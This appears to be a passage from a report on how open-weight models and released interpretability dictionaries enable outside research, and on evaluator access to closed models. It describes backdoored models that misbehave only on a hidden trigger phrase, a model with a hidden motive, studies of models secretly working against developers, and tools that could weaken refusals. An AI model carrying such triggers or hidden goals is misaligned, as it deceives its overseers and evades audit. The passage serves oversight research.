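The SAEs were trained on the base model, which had not been trained to decline questions, yet their latents changed refusals in the chat model. Chat training therefore seems to have used a mechanism already in the base model. Ferrando and colleagues found similar patterns in Gemma 2 9B, and in Llama 3.1 8B with the Llama Scope dictionaries, but the effects on refusals were weaker in both. Predicting errors was harder. In another small Gemma chat model, they looked for a latent that distinguished wrong answers from right ones. Given a randomly chosen answer of each kind, the best latent separated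 them correctly about 73% of the time, which is better than chance but far too unreliable to serve as a warning.

Outsiders have also used dictionaries released by companies to challenge popular claims. In 2026, Ma and colleagues used Gemma Scope 2 to test supposed reasoning latents. Because the dictionaries are public, anyone who disagrees can examine the same latents.

### Who counts as an outsider?

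Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, co-wrote the papers on transcoders, Matryoshka SAEs and name recognition. Senthooran Rajamanoharan, who has also worked on SAEs there, co-wrote the name-recognition paper. Ferrando and Obeso did the name-recognition work in the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS) programme, in which experienced researchers supervise newcomers. Dunefsky and Chlenski began working on transcoders in the same programme, under Nanda.

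Company employees therefore helped to develop these methods. Google's adoption of Matryoshka training looks less surprising given that the head of the team had worked on it. But outside researchers did much of the work, with outside grants, on models that anyone could download. Open weights probably make this kind of supervision much easier, since a Google employee can give a student a project on Gemma without arranging access to Gemini.

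The *circuit-tracer* library also drew on work from inside and outside the companies. According to Anthropic, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote it as Anthropic fellows, with Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey as mentors. Decode Research, where Curt Tigges was science lead, connected it to Neuronpedia. Hanna and Tigges had previously traced circuits through Pythia's checkpoints together. The library applied Anthropic's version of an idea that outsiders had developed, and its graphs for Gemma used transcoders from Google, a competitor.

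### How much do researchers use the models and dictionaries?

Miller and colleagues measured each model family's popularity in two ways. They counted papers with at least two citations that mention the family in the title or abstract, and they ranked models by 2024 downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. They also read up to 100 of the most-cited papers for each family.

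| Family | Papers that mention it | Download rank | Papers that needed the weights, out of those reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1,163 | 1 | 49 of 100 |
| Llama 2 | 522 | 75 | 58 of 100 |
| Falcon | 229 | 10 | 12 of 100 |
| Llama 3 | 226 | 55 | 50 of 100 |
| Mistral | 197 | 27 | 66 of 100 |
| Qwen | 35 | 15 | 11 of 35 |
| Phi-3 | 11 | 25 | 6 of 11 |
| Qwen1.5 | 11 | 187 | 6 of 11 |

Falcon ranked far above Llama 2 in downloads, but among the most-cited papers, almost five times as many needed Llama 2's weights as Falcon's. People may download a model for a product, a course or an automated test, and a paper may mention a model only as a comparison. Paper counts also favour older models. When the researchers collected the papers in September 2024, GPT-2 had been available for more than four years longer than Llama 2. Chinese researchers often download models from other websites, so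 Hugging Face's download counts probably understate the use of Qwen.

Nobody appears to have published comparable figures for the dictionary sets, and such figures would be even harder to interpret. Gemma Scope contains more than 2,000 SAEs, so one project could download hundreds of files, while a researcher who browses the latents on Neuronpedia would download none. Papers often cite a set only as background.

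Ferrando and colleagues used both Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, and Anthropic's fellows built on Google's transcoders. Researchers also release their own sets. For example, Neuronpedia's *Gemma-2-2B* page lists Matryoshka SAEs that David Chanin released in April 2025, a month after the paper by Bussmann and colleagues. These cases show that people reuse released SAEs and transcoders, but not how often they do so or how well the resulting studies hold up.

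### Did easy models distract researchers from harder subjects?

Open models may also have narrowed research. One could argue that researchers spent years explaining simple behaviour in GPT-2 and a few other small models because these were so convenient, and neglected harder subjects such as long chains of reasoning, deception or the largest open models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues' count partly supports this, since many researchers kept using weak models when better ones would have run on the same hardware.

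In *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the related complaint that much interpretability research has put discovery first and paid little attention to how the results could improve models. But their survey also lists over 200 papers relevant to such improvements.

The best answer to the objection is that methods from small models have carried over to larger ones. Dunefsky and colleagues tested transcoders on models with at most 1.4 billion parameters, and nine months later Anthropic published its study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Bussmann and colleagues tested their training method on models with up to about 2 billion parameters, and Google applied it to one with 27 billion. Even if small open models had been scarce, outsiders could not have studied the internals of GPT-4 or Claude instead, because they had no access to them.

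This answer is stronger for methods than for discoveries about how models behave. A training technique that works on a 2-billion-parameter model may work just as well on a larger one, but the latents for unknown names had weaker effects in the larger models that Ferrando and colleagues tried. The answer also does not explain why more outsiders didn't move to the larger open models they could have run.

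## Who decides which models outsiders can study?

Ferrando and colleagues could study how Gemma recognises names because Google had published both the model and sparse autoencoders trained on it. Few organisations can afford to train a capable language model, so a handful of companies decide which models outsiders can study, and those companies can stop releasing them.

Much of this research uses Meta's Llama models. In April 2026, Meta released Llama's successor, Muse Spark, without publishing the weights. It did publish the weights of another model, Muse Glimmer, in August, as Hindustan Times reported. Researchers can keep using the Llama models they have downloaded, but they can't use them to see what happens inside Muse Spark.

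The table shows how Epoch AI classified access to eight models in May 2026, with their scores on its capabilities index.

| Model | Developer | Released | Access | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | Meta | April 2026 | API only | 155.1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot (China) | April 2026 | Open weights, unrestricted | 151.6 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | Alibaba (China) | March 2026 | API only | 149.1 |
| GLM-5 | Z.ai (China) | February 2026 | Open weights, unrestricted | 146.6 |
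| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek (China) | December 2025 | Open weights, unrestricted | 146.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba (China) | July 2025 | Open weights, unrestricted | 145.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | August 2025 | Open weights, unrestricted | 140.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Google | April 2026 | Open weights, restricted use | – |

The four highest-scoring open-weight models in the table are all Chinese. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is almost 11 points behind Kimi K2.6, although it is eight months older, and Epoch gave no score for Gemma 4. Lambert wrote in February 2026 that until about a year earlier, the open models people discussed had almost always been Llama models. Researchers in both the United States and China used Llama for their experiments, but Qwen has since replaced it as the default. Alibaba does not release the weights of all its models, and Epoch lists Qwen3-Max, which has about a trillion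 parameters, as available only through an API.

Google has a special influence on interpretability because it publishes dictionaries as well as models. It keeps its Gemini models closed, so outsiders study the smaller Gemma models. No outside group has published a dictionary set as large as Gemma Scope 2, and others would struggle to replace Google's releases if it stopped publishing them.

### Licences and hosting

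DeepSeek-R1 has an MIT licence, and gpt-oss and Qwen3 have the Apache 2.0 licence. Both licences let anyone study, change and republish the weights, as long as they keep the legal notices. Meta wrote its own licence for Llama 3.1, which bans certain uses and requires anyone who distributes a model trained with Llama's help to put "Llama" at the start of its name. Google's licence for Gemma 2 requires anyone who distributes a modified version to bind its recipients to Google's list of prohibited uses.

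None of these four licences gives the developer a say over what researchers publish about a model's internals. The differences between them matter more when a researcher wants to release something made from the model, such as a version fine-tuned to have a hidden behaviour for others to test their tools on. A tool can also have stricter terms than the model it describes. For example, Qwen3's licence lets people modify the model for any purpose, but Qwen-Scope's terms rule out some uses.

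Most released dictionaries are on Hugging Face. In September 2026, Nvidia confirmed that it was buying the company for $12.93 billion and promised to leave the site open, according to The Next Web. Permissive licences let others host copies, but much research software fetches models and dictionaries directly from Hugging Face, so even a change to the site could break experiments. Downloadable files are still a safer basis for research than a hosted service such as Goodfire's API, which has been withdrawn.

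### Do open weights make AI safer?

People who favour open weights argue that safety research needs many independent groups to examine the same model, including groups its developer would not have chosen. With public weights, these groups don't need permission from a company whose claims they may want to challenge.

Supporters also argue that outsiders can help fix problems. In September 2026, Ai2, OLMo's developer, described how Goodfire used OLMo's public training materials to trace unwanted behaviour to individual training examples and test targeted fixes. Anthropic found faulty training examples for Claude Opus 4.6, but outsiders could not have traced them because they had neither the model's weights nor its training data. The OLMo example supports publishing data and code as well as weights, which most developers of open-weight models do not do.

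The main argument against publishing the most capable models is that nobody can undo it. If someone uses a hosted model to prepare a cyberattack, the company can block the account, add a filter or withdraw the model. It can do none of this to copies on other people's computers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that users can remove an open model's safeguards more easily than a hosted model's. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) also notes that closed release slows the spread of harmful abilities, giving governments and civil society more time to prepare.

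Critics can extend this argument to interpretability tools, which might help someone weaken a model's refusals. Supporters can reply that anyone with the weights can already retrain the model, so a dictionary adds precision but not a fundamentally new ability. That is a good reply for the dictionaries released so far, but a future tool could make tampering much easier.

Much of the disagreement is about how much difference one release makes. If several comparable models are already public, withholding another protects few people and deprives researchers of a model to study. Releasing the first open model with a dangerous ability could cause large and permanent harm. But open models trail closed ones by only a few months, so one company's refusal to release such a model may not delay the danger for long unless other developers also refuse.

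Most outside interpretability research uses models with fewer than about 30 billion parameters, so keeping the very largest models closed would do little damage to current work. It would do more damage to research on abilities that only the most capable models have. Bucknall and Trager found that researchers had already dropped some such projects because they could not get access.

### What researchers need from a closed model

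Structured access is a possible compromise in which a company keeps the weights and lets approved researchers run experiments under its control. To find out how much access would be enough, Bucknall and Trager defined 19 forms of access in five groups. They counted how often published safety research used each form and interviewed researchers about which ones they needed. The last column of the table summarises what ordinary APIs offered in 2026, based on the studies discussed in earlier sections.

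| Group | Forms of access | Ordinary closed APIs |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Automated prompts; token scores; choice of sampling method | Prompts yes; token probabilities for only some models |
| Fine-tuning | Training on examples, with a custom loss function, or by reinforcement learning | Limited, for some models |
| Inspecting | Parameters; activations and attention; gradients; embeddings and residual stream; custom calculations on these | No |
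| Modifying | Parameters; activations and attention; embeddings and residual stream; custom functions | No |
| Information | Training data; checkpoints; families of related models; architecture and training details | Very little |

Researchers who test behaviour could do much of their work by sampling from a model, preferably after fine-tuning it. Interpretability was among the fields that needed the most access, because it often required both inspecting and modifying a model's internals. The "research API" that Bucknall and Trager recommended would provide token scores, fine-tuning, related models, more information about each model, and continued access to old versions after new ones come out, but it did not include inspecting or modifying internals as a core feature.

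They expected access to internals to become more important if interpretability produced reliable, standard methods. The researchers they interviewed disagreed about how likely that was. Outsiders can develop methods on open models, but they cannot show that the methods are reliable on closed models without access to those models' internals.

On one point, access has become worse, because the GPT-5 family does not give users the token probabilities that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 do.

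Casper and colleagues make a stronger case for access to internals, at least for auditors. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a prompt contains a particular three-word phrase. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion such phrases, so an auditor has almost no chance of finding the right one by trying them through an API. Gradients would help her narrow the search, and fine-tuning might bring out the behaviour even if she never found the phrase.

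Casper and colleagues also argue that a behavioural test can show that a model fails on certain prompts without showing why. The company might then train the model to pass on those prompts without fixing the cause. They therefore want auditors to have access to the model's internals as well as documentation, code and data.

Current tools often fail even with full access, which weakens this argument. They failed in most attempts at Anthropic's audit of a model with a known hidden motive. Access to internals lets auditors run more tests, but finding no problems would not prove that a model was safe.

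### Why companies find this hard to provide

Software that serves a commercial model normally discards activations as soon as it has used them. To let outsiders study them, a company would have to build and secure a separate service. It would also have to handle a large amount of data. In a model with the dimensions of Kimi K2.5, storing the residual stream at every layer takes

$$61 \times 7{,}168 \times 2 \approx 0.87 \text{ million bytes per token}.$$

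The activations for 2.3 million tokens would take up as much space as the model's weights. A company can make the weights harder to steal by limiting how much data can leave its servers, but that limit would also prevent researchers from exporting activations on this scale.

NDIF avoids most of the problem by returning only the results a researcher asks for. A company could do the same and inspect the results before releasing them. Raw activations would still reveal parts of the architecture, such as the number of layers.

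### What the embedded evaluators can see

Earlier arrangements mostly gave evaluators access to what models wrote. OpenAI has let outside groups test early checkpoints before release since GPT-4. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let the non-profit METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. That reasoning is text a model produces while working towards an answer, not a record of its activations.

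In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let evaluators work inside their companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said they would have "employee-like access". The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that in the negotiations that followed, both companies initially wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

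On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive such access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four evaluators on 16 November. The next table summarises the terms.

| Evaluator | Work and access | What the terms reveal about access to internals |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with company computers, office space and internal tools | Details of model architecture are off limits |
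| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | METR can sample from checkpoints |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, studying whether models might secretly work against their developers | Apollo gets selected models and checkpoints |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks on site, reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests | The work concerns tests of behaviour |
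| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging training runs | Goodfire analyses internals |

Goodfire is the clearest example of an outside organization that can study a closed model's activations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's statement that Goodfire will use its own platform to "analyze model internals". The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购* that Goodfire's access includes internal signals from training. Neither account suggests that Goodfire can take away a copy of the weights.

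For the others, access to a "checkpoint" could mean anything from sending it prompts to opening the file and reading the weights. OpenAI's description of METR's work mentions sampling, which requires only prompts, but Apollo's terms are less clear.

METR has broader access at Anthropic, but the announced terms don't confirm that it can record Claude's activations. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the internal systems METR can use as roughly equivalent to those of the company's risk teams, which might include interpretability tools. But raw activations would reveal some of the architecture that METR is not supposed to see. Anthropic could solve this by giving METR tools that hide those details.

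### Who controls the findings?

The terms also determine what the public will learn. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes Anthropic's commitment not to veto METR's publications. The company can require METR to remove narrow, predefined categories of information, but METR may tell readers whether it thought the removals were justified. Other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing Anthropic's work on biological and chemical risks, needs the company's approval to publish.

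Apollo plans to publish two reports from its work at OpenAI. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation with an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

Goodfire's work is intended mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although the company says it will also publish what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement resembles contract work. Goodfire is the only one of OpenAI's evaluators with a clear role in studying model internals, but its work looks the least like an independent audit. Anthropic invested $1 million in Goodfire in 2025, and The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'* reports that OpenAI considered buying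 it.

Anthropic faces a similar question about Accenture, the first embedded evaluator it named. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

Critics say that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for security or intellectual property reasons and chooses which employees Apollo can interview. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed.

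Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said evaluators could ask to speak to employees who were not on an approved list. The criticism is fair, since an employee would not normally need permission to talk to colleagues. But the evaluators' access to unreleased checkpoints and training data goes well beyond what ordinary customers get.

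### What governments can require

Government evaluators can also need a company's consent to test a model. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, reports that Anthropic declined to let the UK's AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. According to the Financial Times' sources, the decision worried people in the government and the institute.

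The European Union has more formal powers. Article 92 of its AI Act allows the European Commission to evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether its provider is following the law or to investigate serious risks. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. The article does not name activations or weights, but the other technical means could include them. The power belongs to the Commission, so a university researcher who wants to study a closed model for her own project still has to persuade the company.
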